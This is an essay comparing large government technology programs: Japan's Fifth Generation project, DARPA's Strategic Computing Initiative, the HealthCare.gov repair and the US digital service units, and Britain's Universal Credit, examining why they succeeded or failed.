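Japan and the United States each funded a large program to build machine intelligence, meaning computers that could reason, see or understand speech. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project ran from 1982 to 1993, and the American Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993. Machine intelligence has no test of success comparable to a bomb exploding or a missile flying, so each program took on a more concrete goal. Japan would build a new kind of computer, and the United States would build three military systems.

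### Japan's bet on logic programming

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry sponsored the Fifth Generation project. In April 1982 the ministry and the country's computer makers set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). The companies lent it researchers for a few years at a time and did further work under contract. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

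The first four generations of computers differed mainly in their electronic parts, beginning with vacuum tubes and transistors. The fifth was supposed to work differently. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, its core function would be logical inference from a store of knowledge. ICOT chose logic programming as the method and designed its software and machines around it.

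In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of the list of steps that makes up an ordinary program, and the computer looks for a proof. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Mari's parent, and a rule states that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Asked for Mari's grandparent, the computer finds that Ken is Mari's parent, then that Aiko is Ken's parent, and answers "Aiko." With thousands of rules, there are many possible chains of reasoning, and most don't produce an answer.

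A parallel inference machine shares this work among many processors. If a rule has several conditions, different processors can check them at the same time. But some lines of reasoning end immediately while others keep branching, so dividing the work in advance leaves many processors idle. ICOT wrote a programming language, KL1, and an operating system, PIMOS, that could move work between processors while a program was running. It built five models of the machine, with about 1,000 processors in total.

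In the project's three stages, ICOT worked first on machines that made one inference at a time, then on parallel machines, and finally on applications for them. It planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and the budget depended on results. ICOT remained committed to logic programming throughout.

ICOT delivered its prototype in 1992 and reported that some programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster in parallel than on a single processor. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes a theorem prover that settled some open problems in algebra. Both accounts come from ICOT, but mathematicians could check the proofs themselves.

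The ministry organized a committee to assess the project around the time it ended. The committee thought highly of the research but concluded that it was too far from market needs for companies to turn it into products within a few years. The major software also ran only on ICOT's own machines. ICOT spent two more years, until March 1995, rewriting the best of this software for ordinary computers. Annual funding fell from ¥7.2 billion in fiscal 1991 to ¥1.3 billion in fiscal 1993.

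The project therefore built the computer it had set out to build, but the industry that was supposed to benefit did not want it.

### DARPA's pyramid

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office and had helped design a forerunner of the internet, proposed what became the Strategic Computing Initiative. The program spent just over $1 billion, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew its support before the book was finished. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's files and found many of their documents in the attics and garages of former staff. Their account is therefore incomplete, but more independent than ICOT's reports on itself.

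Kahn pictured the program as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster computers possible, those computers would run better AI software, and that software would lead to intelligent machines. He saw his main job as developing this base of technology and the researchers who worked on it. He thought nobody could know in advance what products would follow, and said that asking for them was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

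DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to persuade Congress to pay for the program. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* argues that Cooper also understood how uncertain the research was, but knew that a bigger budget required specific promises. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper had a new manager, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan. Her version, dated October 28, included one application for each military service. The needs of these applications would now determine the research lower in the pyramid. Worry about the Fifth Generation project helped Cooper sell the plan to Congress.

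All three applications required expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The Army's vehicle also needed computer vision, the pilot's aid needed speech recognition, and the Navy's battle-management system needed to understand written English. The table gives the main targets from 1983 and what became of them.

| Part of the program | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | It avoided obstacles in tests in 1987, but DARPA soon canceled it |
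| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Help a pilot in real time with everything from navigation to tactics | Contractors produced useful components but no complete assistant |
| Battle management (Navy) | Assess enemy forces, propose and simulate strikes, and explain the plan | The Navy got two expert systems that it used for planning and analysis |
| Speech recognition | Recognize 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy cockpit | Met or exceeded the plan's goals, in Roland and Shiman's judgment |
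| Vision and expert systems | Produce general software that many applications could use | Neither worked in a general form |

The plan also included timelines running to 1993, which Roland and Shiman compare to a PERT chart. They argue that, as with Polaris and Atlas, an elaborate structure helped sell the program but had little to do with its daily work. But Polaris had a permanent team of engineers behind its charts, whereas the people at DARPA who understood how the parts of the program should fit together soon left.

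### How the goals moved

Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left within a few months in 1985. DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting, during the program's ten years. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long.

Money became a problem at the same time. The acting director, James Tegnalia, preferred weapons to computers and held back some of the program's funds. In December 1985 a new law required automatic cuts across the federal budget. President Reagan exempted his missile-defense program, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb that program's share of the cuts. The 1983 plan for machine intelligence had assumed $150 million a year, but only $104 million was available for fiscal 1986. The machine intelligence budget peaked at $132 million in 1988 and had fallen below $100 million by 1990.

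Each manager decided what to protect from the cuts. The AI managers spread them evenly, so Carnegie Mellon University, for example, bought one autonomous vehicle instead of five. Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, cut his prototype machines by less than 4 percent and everything else, including the software tools for programming them, by 86 percent. In 1993 GAO criticized DARPA for overemphasizing hardware while the software was still too primitive to make such machines useful. Squires's choice in 1986 probably contributed to that imbalance.

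Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, doubted that the program's central goal was achievable yet. He compared pursuing AI to trying to row to the Moon, which would fail however many rowers were added. He preferred to fund technologies that were already advancing quickly, which at the time meant parallel computers. Spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and Schwartz ended the autonomous vehicle project.

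In 1989 Squires wrote a plan for a second phase, which moved machine intelligence from its own level of the pyramid into the general category of software. DARPA never released the plan. The agency gradually turned to high-performance computing, which aimed to solve large numerical problems in science and engineering. Squires wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. Anyone could check whether that goal had been met, but meeting it did not require machine intelligence. Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, and nobody formally explained to Congress what had happened to its original goal.

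Schwartz's decisions were reasonable given what he knew, and continuing to pay for the vehicle might have wasted more money. But the program lost its measurable targets one at a time. No outside review compared its results with Cooper's promises, whereas Japan's ministry did ask a committee to evaluate its project.

### Advances that did not arrive

Strategic Computing started its applications at the same time as the research they depended on. The designers of the land vehicle had to use existing technology and leave room for components that nobody had invented yet. The Air Force had also overlapped stages of work on its missiles, but its engineers knew rockets could fly, whereas nobody knew whether a computer could see well enough to drive across open country.

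The 1983 plan estimated that the vehicle's vision system would have to process 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while existing machines processed 30 to 40 million. The vehicle's expert system would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

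Faster computers would not have been enough. Vision researchers never found a method that could reliably turn millions of data points into a coherent picture of a scene. Engineers could build expert systems that handled uncertainty or chained rules together, but could not combine these abilities in one general tool. Expert systems could still be useful for narrow jobs. One Navy system that tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours. The Navy could test early versions from 1986, which probably helped, but the job was also much easier than autonomous driving.

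Parallel computers did not fill the gap either. Many numerical problems can be divided among processors before a program runs, as when each processor in a weather model takes one part of the map. AI programs are harder to divide because they often discover what to do next only as they run. Kahn described this difficulty in his draft of May 1983, and it persisted in the American machines throughout the program. ICOT made more progress on it with KL1 and PIMOS, but for a style of programming that most of the industry did not use.

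Meanwhile, ordinary computers improved quickly. According to Kahn's draft, logic machines in 1983 performed about 10,000 inferences a second. Uchida reported that a single Sun workstation reached 2 million when ICOT converted its software to run on commercial computers. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and some of the improvement came from a better compiler. Even so, a buyer in 1993 had much less reason to choose a specialized machine. DARPA had made a similar mistake by buying researchers LISP machines, computers designed for an AI programming language, just as the field was turning to workstations.

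Some people who worked on Strategic Computing blame the budget cuts for its failure. The cuts did do damage, since the vehicle and battle-management projects never received some of the expected parallel computers. But the AI managers spread the 1986 cuts evenly, and speech recognition still met its goals while vision did not. The Fifth Generation project kept to one technical approach for its full term and still failed to produce a computer that industry wanted. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. This seems the better explanation, though with steadier management it might have become clear sooner and at lower cost.

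### Whether by-products count

Strategic Computing missed its main goal, while the Fifth Generation project built its prototype but gave companies nothing they could soon sell. Defenders of both point to other benefits, including the people the programs trained. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped 120 students earn master's degrees and 100 earn doctorates. In Japan, about 30 researchers from the Fifth Generation project moved to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993.

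Strategic Computing also helped show that computers with thousands of processors could do useful work. It supported the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 simple processors, and Intel's research on parallel computers. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, but the wider effort in high-performance computing continued. The program also supported MOSIS, a service through which university researchers could have their chip designs manufactured.

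Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART, a tool for planning military transport, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. If this is true, a single tool that was not among Strategic Computing's original applications repaid the AI research. But the value of better logistics in a war is hard to calculate, and people defending an AI budget have a reason to choose a high figure.

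Counting a program's by-products is fair in principle, because research often produces unexpected results. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail on 85 percent of its attempts, so a single failure is a poor reason to condemn the agency. They conclude that Strategic Computing failed to achieve machine intelligence but probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program.

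A billion dollars of research will almost always produce something useful, so before crediting a program with its by-products, one has to ask what the same researchers would have done with ordinary grants. MOSIS, for example, began before Strategic Computing, which only helped it grow. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web during the same period with almost no financial support, and wonders what Strategic Computing might have achieved by funding networks instead of AI. DARPA initially kept networking out of the program, partly because the manager responsible wanted to avoid the publicity and politics.

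The two founders would probably have disagreed about the verdict as well. Kahn had wanted trained researchers, better equipment and a stronger technology base from the beginning, so he saw these as goals rather than by-products. Cooper had promised Congress a vehicle, a pilot's aid and a battle-management system, and only the last went into regular use. If the plan had also set targets for Kahn's goals, such as the number of researchers trained or of outside laboratories using the new machines, Congress could have judged them without relying on a list of successes that DARPA drew up afterward.

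## HealthCare.gov and the American digital service units

HealthCare.gov needed no scientific breakthrough, unlike the machines DARPA wanted in the 1980s. The website had to create accounts for people, check their details against government records, and let them compare and choose health insurance plans. It opened on October 1, 2013, and only six people selected a plan that day. Two months later it worked for most users, even though the repair team had corrected the existing software instead of starting again. The case is useful for studying organization because the management changed far more than the task or the technology.

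The fullest account is by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG, 2016), whose staff interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents.

### Late policy and divided management

The Affordable Care Act, which became law in March 2010, called for an insurance marketplace in every state by January 2014. The federal government had to run one for any state that did not build its own. A small team first spent three months and about $17 million building a site that only displayed information about plans. It worked well, and officials later thought this might have led them to underestimate how hard the full version would be.

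In January 2011 the department moved the project to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs. CMS had the money and technical staff that the original office lacked, but it split up the team, sending policy staff to one division and technical staff to another, while a third managed the contracts. Nobody below the head of CMS was responsible for the whole project. When investigators asked which division led it, employees named four different ones.

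CMS also settled many policies too late for engineers to build on them. Some officials had expected as few as eight states to use the federal site, but 36 eventually did. One late decision was whether every member of a family had to verify their identity or only one. CGI Federal, the main contractor, warned in weekly reports from February 2012 that unfinished requirements were delaying the work. But it kept to the normal chain of command instead of alerting the head of CMS directly.

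Politics caused some of the delay. Twenty-six states sued over the law within a year, and the Supreme Court did not uphold its central requirement until June 2012. A better manager could not have removed that uncertainty, but could have set a deadline for changes to the requirements, which CMS was still revising in 2013.

The project nominally used iterative delivery. CGI Federal proposed agile development, in which engineers build and test software in short cycles, often of two weeks. According to the company, CMS often changed the requirements mid-cycle. The board that approved changes frequently canceled its meetings, which delayed the next cycle. The public also had no early version of the enrollment system to try, so CMS could not learn from users before the launch.

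### Sixty contracts and no integrator

The inspector general counted 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to a summary on the research site beSpacific. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) reports 62 contracts and task orders, for which CMS had committed $840 million by March 2014.

CMS believed it was acting as its own systems integrator, as it had when it introduced Medicare's drug benefit in 2006, but few of its staff had experience with a project of this size. Their inexperience showed most clearly in the account system, which a company called QSSI built. QSSI planned for less traffic because it thought many visitors would browse plans without creating an account. CMS then postponed the browsing tool, which would have required an account anyway, and QSSI did not know that every visitor would have to use the account system.

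CGI Federal's contract gave the company little reason to control costs. CMS agreed to pay the company's allowable costs plus a fixed fee, so the government also paid for the hours spent correcting defects. The estimated value of six key contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million, and CGI Federal's contract alone rose from $58 million to $207 million. Much of the increase paid for added or changed work, but GAO found about 40 cases in which CMS employees had ordered work without authority, at a cost of over $30 million. CMS eventually refused to pay about $267,000 in fees, equal to 2 percent of the fees it paid the company.

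CMS also gave technical instructions without making sure its contractor could carry them out. In January 2012 it told CGI Federal to use an unfamiliar type of database, despite the company's concerns. Staff on both sides later blamed the database for continuing problems. But QSSI hired enough people who knew the same product and used it on another part of the system without similar trouble, so CGI Federal's staffing was probably a bigger problem than the database.

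### Eighteen warnings and a fixed date

Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 documented warnings about the project. One consulting firm's reports on technical faults went only to technical staff, and another's advice on management went only to senior officials. Several reviewers recommended putting one person in charge. CMS responded in early 2013 by giving the job to its chief operating officer, but it never formally announced the appointment, and the officer kept all existing duties.

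The independent reviewers found many of the main faults, but they could not stop the project, and CMS did not bring their findings together for someone who could.

In July 2013 CGI Federal missed the deadline for a fairly simple tool that would let people create accounts early. A week later, CMS found 105 defects in it. In August CMS increased its own staff on the project from 51 to 111 and began postponing features, including the Spanish-language site. By then the parts were arriving too late for an end-to-end test, in which testers follow an application through every connected system.

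CMS postponed its review of the site's readiness from March to September. GAO found that the agency then launched the site without verifying that it met its performance requirements. On September 26, officials learned that the site could handle far fewer users than planned. They asked the company supplying the site's computing capacity to double it within 72 hours.

CMS leaders never formally discussed a delay. Some staff thought the law required the site to open on October 1, but the department had chosen that date. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1. The White House had publicly committed to October, and some officials feared that a delay would help opponents repeal the law. The Polaris office also had a fixed date, but it accepted a shorter-range missile early enough to build and test it, while CMS made most of its cuts in the last two months.

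On HealthCare.gov's first day, 250,000 people used the site at once, five times as many as officials had expected, and it began to fail within two hours. A partial government shutdown started the same morning and kept many CMS employees from working for 16 days.

### The repair

At first, staff worked from several command centers, and contractors could monitor only their own systems. On October 22 the department put Jeffrey Zients, a former acting White House budget director, in charge of the repair. The government's chief technology officer recruited engineers from leading technology firms.

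HHS OIG describes shared leadership during the recovery, though popular accounts credit the recovery to having one person in charge. Zients worked alongside CMS leaders, and some of the outside engineers took lead roles. Having so many managers could have made the confusion worse, but everyone the investigators interviewed about this period said the team worked efficiently. CMS also hired QSSI as systems integrator.

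The team began moving its operations to a single center in Maryland in late October. Policy staff worked with the engineers there, so someone correcting an error message could ask them what the site was supposed to do. Managers assigned tasks by skill, regardless of which company or agency employed the person. One group worked on speed and capacity, and another on defects in the code.

The engineers also needed better information. One recalled that in the early days they often learned about outages from CNN. CMS bought monitoring tools that displayed the site's performance on a shared screen, which let the team see problems as they developed.

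The account system needed fixing first, because it kept engineers from properly examining the software behind it. QSSI repaired the account system while CGI Federal built a substitute in case the repair failed. In the core system, engineers found operations that requested data more than 100 times when one or two requests should have been enough.

The board that approved changes now met every day and ranked fixes by how much they would help. Engineers from different employers could work on the same fault and get a decision quickly. CMS also commissioned replacements for three important components, so the team had alternatives if its repairs failed.

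| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time the site was working | 42 percent in early November 2013 | Over 90 percent at the end of November |
| Simultaneous users | The site failed with 250,000 on the first day | More than 35,000 in December 2013, and up to 250,000 in the second enrollment period |
| Median time to log in | 18.46 seconds in the first enrollment period | 3.21 seconds in the second |
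| Notice when postponing a shopping tool | 11 days before enrollment opened in 2013 | 5 months before it opened in 2014 |

The December recovery was only partial. The repaired site's proven capacity was still below the about 50,000 simultaneous users CMS had originally expected, and the site put people in a virtual waiting room when traffic was too heavy. Even so, 5.4 million people had selected a health plan by the end of the first enrollment period.

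The second year is better evidence for the new methods because the team had time to plan. In April 2014 managers cut about half of the features their colleagues had requested. In September they released a new application form to people who qualified to enroll outside the normal period, and then extended it to all new customers. The site had no system outages during the second enrollment period.

The team still had unusual advantages. Fixing the site was a presidential priority, and senior officials took turns on 24-hour shifts to make decisions, a schedule staff doubted could last. CMS's ordinary practices improved more slowly. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015) attributes the original failure partly to poor capacity planning and coding errors. Nextgov's *GAO* (2015) reports that auditors still found weak testing, oversight and requirements management more than a year after launch. The contract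 with Accenture, which replaced CGI Federal, grew from $91 million in January 2014 to over $175 million by June. CMS agreed to consider appointing a lead systems integrator for future complex projects, according to Federal Times (2015).

### The US Digital Service and 18F

In August 2014 the White House created the US Digital Service to send teams like the one that repaired HealthCare.gov to other projects. Its first head, Mikey Dickerson, was a former Google engineer who had worked on that repair. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the government, had opened 18F that March. Both were digital service units, meaning central teams of engineers, designers and product managers who build or repair public services. Britain's Government Digital Service was an important model.

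| | US Digital Service | 18F |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | The White House budget office | GSA |
| Funding | Mainly money from Congress | Fees from the agencies it helped |
| Method | Sent small teams to high-priority or failing projects | Built software and advised on purchasing at an agency's request |
| Source of influence | Support from the White House | Agencies' willingness to pay |

GAO evaluated both units in 2016. By then, 18F had worked on 32 projects for 18 agencies, and the Digital Service on 13 projects for 11 agencies. Managers at those agencies gave 18F an average satisfaction score of 4.38 out of 5 and the Digital Service 4.60. The scores are encouraging, but they measure clients' opinions, and neither unit had a complete set of measures for its results.

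GSA's inspector general reported in October 2016 that 18F had lost about $31.7 million since it opened. Its staff spent more than half their time on work they could not bill to clients. Charging agencies fees was supposed to make 18F responsive to them, but it also penalized 18F for developing tools and advice that many agencies could use for free.

Both units also came into conflict with established technology offices. In 2017 the same inspector general found that GSA's technology office had not approved 100 of the 116 software products that 18F was using. Such approvals help protect data, though engineers at a new unit may reasonably find them slow. 18F staff had chosen a setting in their chat software that potentially exposed files in more than 100 online accounts for about five months. GAO found a related problem with the Digital Service, which was that the White House had not clearly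 explained how digital teams inside departments should work with chief information officers, who are legally responsible for their departments' technology.

Login.gov, a shared sign-in service that grew out of both units' work, had a more serious failure. GSA's inspector general reported in 2023 that GSA had misled agencies about whether the service met a federal standard for checking identity. GSA had billed them more than $10 million for services that did not meet it.

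### Direct File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) developed Direct File, a free website for filing federal income taxes, with help from the Digital Service and 18F. Its launch was almost the opposite of HealthCare.gov's. The IRS limited the 2024 trial to 12 states and people with fairly simple taxes. It admitted small groups first and corrected problems before opening the site to everyone eligible in those states. The IRS accepted 140,803 returns through the site that year.

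In 2025 the IRS expanded the service to 25 states and accepted 296,531 returns. In its user survey, 94 percent of respondents rated the experience excellent or above average, up from 90 percent the year before. These are strong results, although people with simple taxes who finish a return are probably easier to please than the average taxpayer.

The Trump administration ended Direct File before the 2026 filing season. The Treasury Department argued that few people had used it, that it cost about $138 per accepted return, and that private companies could do the job better. About 1 percent of the more than 30 million eligible taxpayers had used the site. The cost per return was high partly because a new service spreads its development costs over few users. Two seasons showed that the software worked, but not how many people would eventually use it or what it would cost at full size.

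### The conversion of one unit and the closure of the other

On January 20, 2025, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the United States DOGE Service and made it the base for his Department of Government Efficiency. The new leadership focused on cutting staff and contracts. It dismissed about 40 of the unit's existing employees in February. Later that month, 21 others resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems.

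GSA closed 18F in early March 2025 and dismissed about 90 people. GSA's technology director said the administration considered the unit's work noncritical.

Trump's order also created a temporary DOGE organization that was due to end on July 4, 2026. In November 2025 the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. Two newer efforts have taken over parts of the digital units' role. The National Design Studio, which Trump created in August 2025 to run for three years, works on the appearance and usability of government websites. Joe Gebbia, a founder of Airbnb, leads it. The US Tech Force, which Kupor's office announced in December 2025, aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms in federal agencies. Neither closely resembles 18F, which agencies could hire to build a system or help them buy one.

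The Digital Service kept working for eight years after the president who created it left office, under presidents of both parties. It could therefore survive without one president's protection, but only if each new president tolerated it. Congress had not fixed its mission in law, so a president could change that mission by order. Naval Reactors had a similar weakness until Congress protected its arrangements in 1984.

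A law would probably have made the conversion slower and easier to challenge in court, but it could not have guaranteed money or competent leaders. 18F and Direct File were both shut down, even though 18F had paying clients and Direct File had satisfied users. Placing engineers inside departments spreads the risk, but those teams can also disappear quickly. Politico reported in April 2025 that nearly all the staff of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service were resigning under pressure from DOGE.

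### Whether the units only repaired websites

Critics argue that digital service units improve the part of government the public sees but leave purchasing rules and old core systems in place. The units were small compared with the problem. Federal agencies planned to spend at least $82 billion on technology in fiscal 2014 and had about 700 major investments (Powner, 2013, *Information Technology*). Even Direct File passed its returns to IRS systems that still depended on software from the 1960s. In 2019 GAO identified ten critical federal systems, aged 8 to 51 years, in particular need of replacement. By early 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them.

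In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the Digital Service, blames many failures on layers of policy and procedure that officials follow even when the result does not work. Engineers who simplify a form usually cannot repeal the rules that made it complicated.

Defenders reply that the units did try to change purchasing. The Digital Service trained contracting officers to buy software in small stages, and 18F asked some bidders to submit working prototypes instead of relying on written proposals. They could do this without new legislation because existing law was more flexible than many officials assumed. CMS used this flexibility for HealthCare.gov, hiring its first contractors fairly quickly under an existing agreement and replacing the main one in January 2014 without a full competition. Its worst purchasing mistakes were unclear requirements and poor supervision,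 which a better law would not have prevented.

Better purchasing does not always lead to a finished system. In 2015, 18F helped California divide a huge contract for a new child welfare system into smaller pieces. Ten years later, the complete system was still not in use. Smaller contracts can make it easier to replace a weak supplier, but the state still needs people who can integrate the pieces for longer than a visiting team usually stays.

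## Universal Credit in the United Kingdom

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age who have no job or low earnings. The Department for Work and Pensions started building it in 2010, largely started again in 2013, and was moving the last people onto it in 2026, almost nine years late. As with HealthCare.gov, a visiting team of engineers helped begin the recovery, but this time the department later hired its own engineers. The basic goal stayed much the same, so we can compare two ways of running the same program.

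### Six benefits and a fixed date

Universal Credit replaces six payments for unemployment, sickness, low income, rent, children and low-paid work. The Department for Work and Pensions, the tax office and local councils each ran some of them. Most shrank as earnings rose, each under its own rules, and some people kept only about 5p of every extra pound they earned. A single benefit could withdraw support at one rate, originally 65p for each extra pound of take-home pay. Universal Credit relied on a new tax office system that would report employees' pay every month so that the benefit could adjust automatically.

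Timmins (2026) tells the full story of Universal Credit in *From disaster to completion*, written for the Institute for Government, a London research organization. Iain Duncan Smith, who championed the reform, became the minister in charge of the department in May 2010. That November, the government promised to take the first claims in October 2013 and finish by October 2017. It called the computer system a development "of moderate scale." David Freud, who joined Duncan Smith as a minister, had estimated in 2007 that a new benefit system would take at least eight years to introduce.

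The department could not explain to auditors how it had chosen October 2013. The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013) reports that the department's usual method, which settles policy before writing software, would have taken until April 2015. Duncan Smith says civil servants gave him the timetable, but civil servants and his adviser say the date was chosen for political reasons, because the next government would find it harder to cancel a benefit that had already started.

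### Agile work under unsuitable contracts

The department chose agile development to meet the date, because engineers could start before the requirements were final. It had never run a large program this way, and this one grew to more than 1,000 people. Policy staff worked in London, much of the development took place nearly 200 miles away in Warrington, and programmers in India wrote much of the code. From these distances, engineers could not easily ask what a rule meant, and many rules did not exist yet. The government put the final regulations before Parliament in December 2012, four months before the first trial.

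By the end of March 2013 the department had spent £303 million on IT, including £125 million to Accenture, £75 million to IBM, £49 million to HP and £16 million to BT. It paid suppliers for time and materials, often without defining in advance what they would deliver, and it carried most of the financial risk. Paying for time can suit agile work, because the customer can change its requirements after each cycle, but somebody must judge whether each cycle produced anything useful. The department had little idea what it was getting, and it gave an average of six project leads three days to check 1,500 timesheets.

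This dependence on contractors had built up over years of outsourcing. In January 2012 the department hired IBM to oversee software development, including IBM's own work. The same month it adopted "Agile 2.0," a mixture of agile and traditional methods. The Cabinet Office, the central department that approved large IT spending, considered that the program had never properly adopted agile before 2013.

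### The 2013 review and reset

The department never settled how the whole system would fit together. For example, it wanted people to change their bank details online but could not agree on the security this required. In October 2012 the Cabinet Office rejected a £55 million plan for hardware and networks as too elaborate and accepted a £2 million stopgap that would support only the trial.

Reviewers had warned about the missing design since 2011. By January 2013 the department had not fully implemented two-thirds of their 2012 recommendations. Its program board could not compare spending with progress, and 50 different people attended as core members that year. Reviewers also found a "good news" culture that discouraged staff from discussing risks.

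In early 2013 the Major Projects Authority, which reviewed the government's largest projects, sent a team to Warrington instead of relying on documents and senior staff. Tom Loosemore, who led the visit, recalled that people burst into tears because they were so relieved to tell someone what was happening. David Pitchford, the authority's head, recommended a "radical assault" on the program and said the government should consider closing it if that failed, according to Timmins (2016). The government paused the program in February, and Pitchford ran it for 13 weeks in what officials called the reset.

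Duncan Smith told Parliament in March that Universal Credit was proceeding exactly as planned. On September 5, the day the auditors published their findings, he promised it would still be on time and within budget (Hansard, 2013). The following February, fewer than 5,000 people were receiving the benefit, compared with almost a million in the original timetable.

The department at first wrote off £34 million of software. The National Audit Office later put the figure at £40.1 million, out of £196.1 million in IT assets, and reported that another £91.0 million would lose all its value by March 2018. The department kept using the software covered by this second sum for several years, so the money was not entirely wasted.

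The program also kept losing its senior responsible owner, the official accountable for delivery. The first retired early in 2012. His successor died after three months in the job, and the next two, including Pitchford, were temporary. Howard Shiplee, who had directed construction for the London Olympics, took over in May 2013 and fell ill that December. The turnover made recovery harder but did not cause the original problems, since reviewers had first complained about the design in November 2011, when the first owner was still in charge.

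### Two systems and an in-house team

During the reset, a small team from the Government Digital Service, which Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude had set up in 2011, began building a separate version from scratch. In November 2013 Maude wanted to abandon the old software, but Duncan Smith and Shiplee won the argument for extending it slowly until the new system was ready. Although the old system needed a lot of manual work, it let staff see how people responded to the new benefit.

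The Government Digital Service withdrew from the program around the start of 2014. The rebuild continued because neither the work nor the department's funding depended on a visiting team any longer.

The department hired scores of engineers, paying above its standard rates, to build its first in-house system in 20 years. They worked in essentially the same room as policy, operations and security staff. Neil Couling, who later ran the program, argues that employing them directly was cheaper and made it easier to reverse mistakes, because even small changes to a standard IT contract require negotiation. Loosemore thinks whether civil servants control the design matters more than who writes the code.

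The new system opened in part of Sutton, in south London, in November 2014. It had 24 claimants with the simplest cases, and more than 100 people monitored them. The department corrected problems before adding harder cases, such as couples with children, and did not accept every type of new claim throughout Sutton until February 2016. National rollout began that May, five Jobcentres (local employment offices) at a time. Reaching the first quarter of the offices took three years, and reaching the rest took nine months.

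The department used the same approach to transfer people from the old benefits, moving about 500 in 2022 before attempting larger numbers. Charities, landlords and councils met program staff every month to report problems, and some claimants were paid to spend days with the designers testing letters and questions.

Couling was the senior responsible owner from September 2014 to March 2025, according to the Institute for Government. When he took over, the program board already had an independent chair. Shiplee had made that change because he did not think he could properly question his own plans.

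### Which changes mattered

Too much changed after 2013 to attribute the program's later success to a single condition, but the order of events rules out some explanations. The Sutton trial began only two months after Couling's appointment, so his long tenure cannot explain why the new software worked, although it probably helped the program survive the next decade. Nor was a long-serving minister enough for success, since Duncan Smith held his post for almost six years, including the whole of the first failure, whereas Couling worked under ten ministers.

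The first attempt failed even though the program had not run out of money. It had spent £425 million by April 2013, close to the planned £431 million. The Treasury had opposed the reform from the start, and *Universal Credit undermined by early Treasury scepticism and lack of capacity* (Brecknell, 2016) reports that this resistance contributed to problems that lasted until late 2015. The Treasury later became more supportive, partly because the chancellor, George Osborne, made Universal Credit about £4 billion less generous than planned. The new benefit would then cost less than the old system in the long run, which gave the Treasury a reason to want it finished.

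The second attempt also had an easier task. Parliament had passed the main rules, staff could learn from the first system, and ministers eventually accepted later dates. An in-house team in 2011 would still have been writing software for an unfinished policy. It might have noticed the problem sooner, but it would probably have missed the October 2013 deadline too.

### Delay, cost and hardship

| Date of plan | Expected completion | Circumstances |
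|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | October 2017 | The government announced the reform |
| 2015 | 2019 | The new software was taking longer than expected |
| July 2016 | March 2022 | Cuts to benefits required new software, and planners added spare time |
| By 2021 | December 2024 | Parliament had capped transfers from the old benefits, and the pandemic had stopped development |
| Late 2022 | 2029 | The government postponed transfers from the sickness benefit to save money |
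| November 2025 | March 2026 | Transfers were going smoothly |

Some of the delay therefore came from politics and the pandemic, not from the way the department built the system. John McGlynn, the program board's last chair, considers 12 years from the reset fairly reasonable for work of this size.

Planned IT spending up to April 2015 rose from £396 million to £637 million between May 2011 and December 2012. The department then expected the whole introduction to cost £2.4 billion by 2023, but inflation and further delays pushed the cost higher. By the department's figures, however, running Universal Credit in 2022–23 cost £349 million less than running the old benefits would have.

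The program's problems also hurt claimants. In 2017 they were supposed to wait six weeks for their first payment, but the charity Citizens Advice reported that waits of 10 or 12 weeks were "not unusual." The department paid only 80 percent of claims in full and on time. Rent arrears rose, some people lost their homes, and food banks reported more demand in areas where the benefit had been introduced. In 2018 auditors found that four in ten people on the new system had financial difficulties, but the auditors gave no comparison with the old benefits.

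Delivery failures made some payments late, but most of the wait was set by policy. The department bases the benefit on a full month's earnings and needs another week to process them. Osborne had added a sixth week purely to save money, and the government dropped it after pressure from Parliament. Claimants could take an advance, but they had to repay it from later payments, and many were already repaying old benefit debts. The department did not accept that Universal Credit caused hardship, and the auditors said it often dismissed evidence from claimants. The department had improved the software by testing it in small steps, but testing could not correct a problem that the department refused to recognize.

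### Delivery success and policy success

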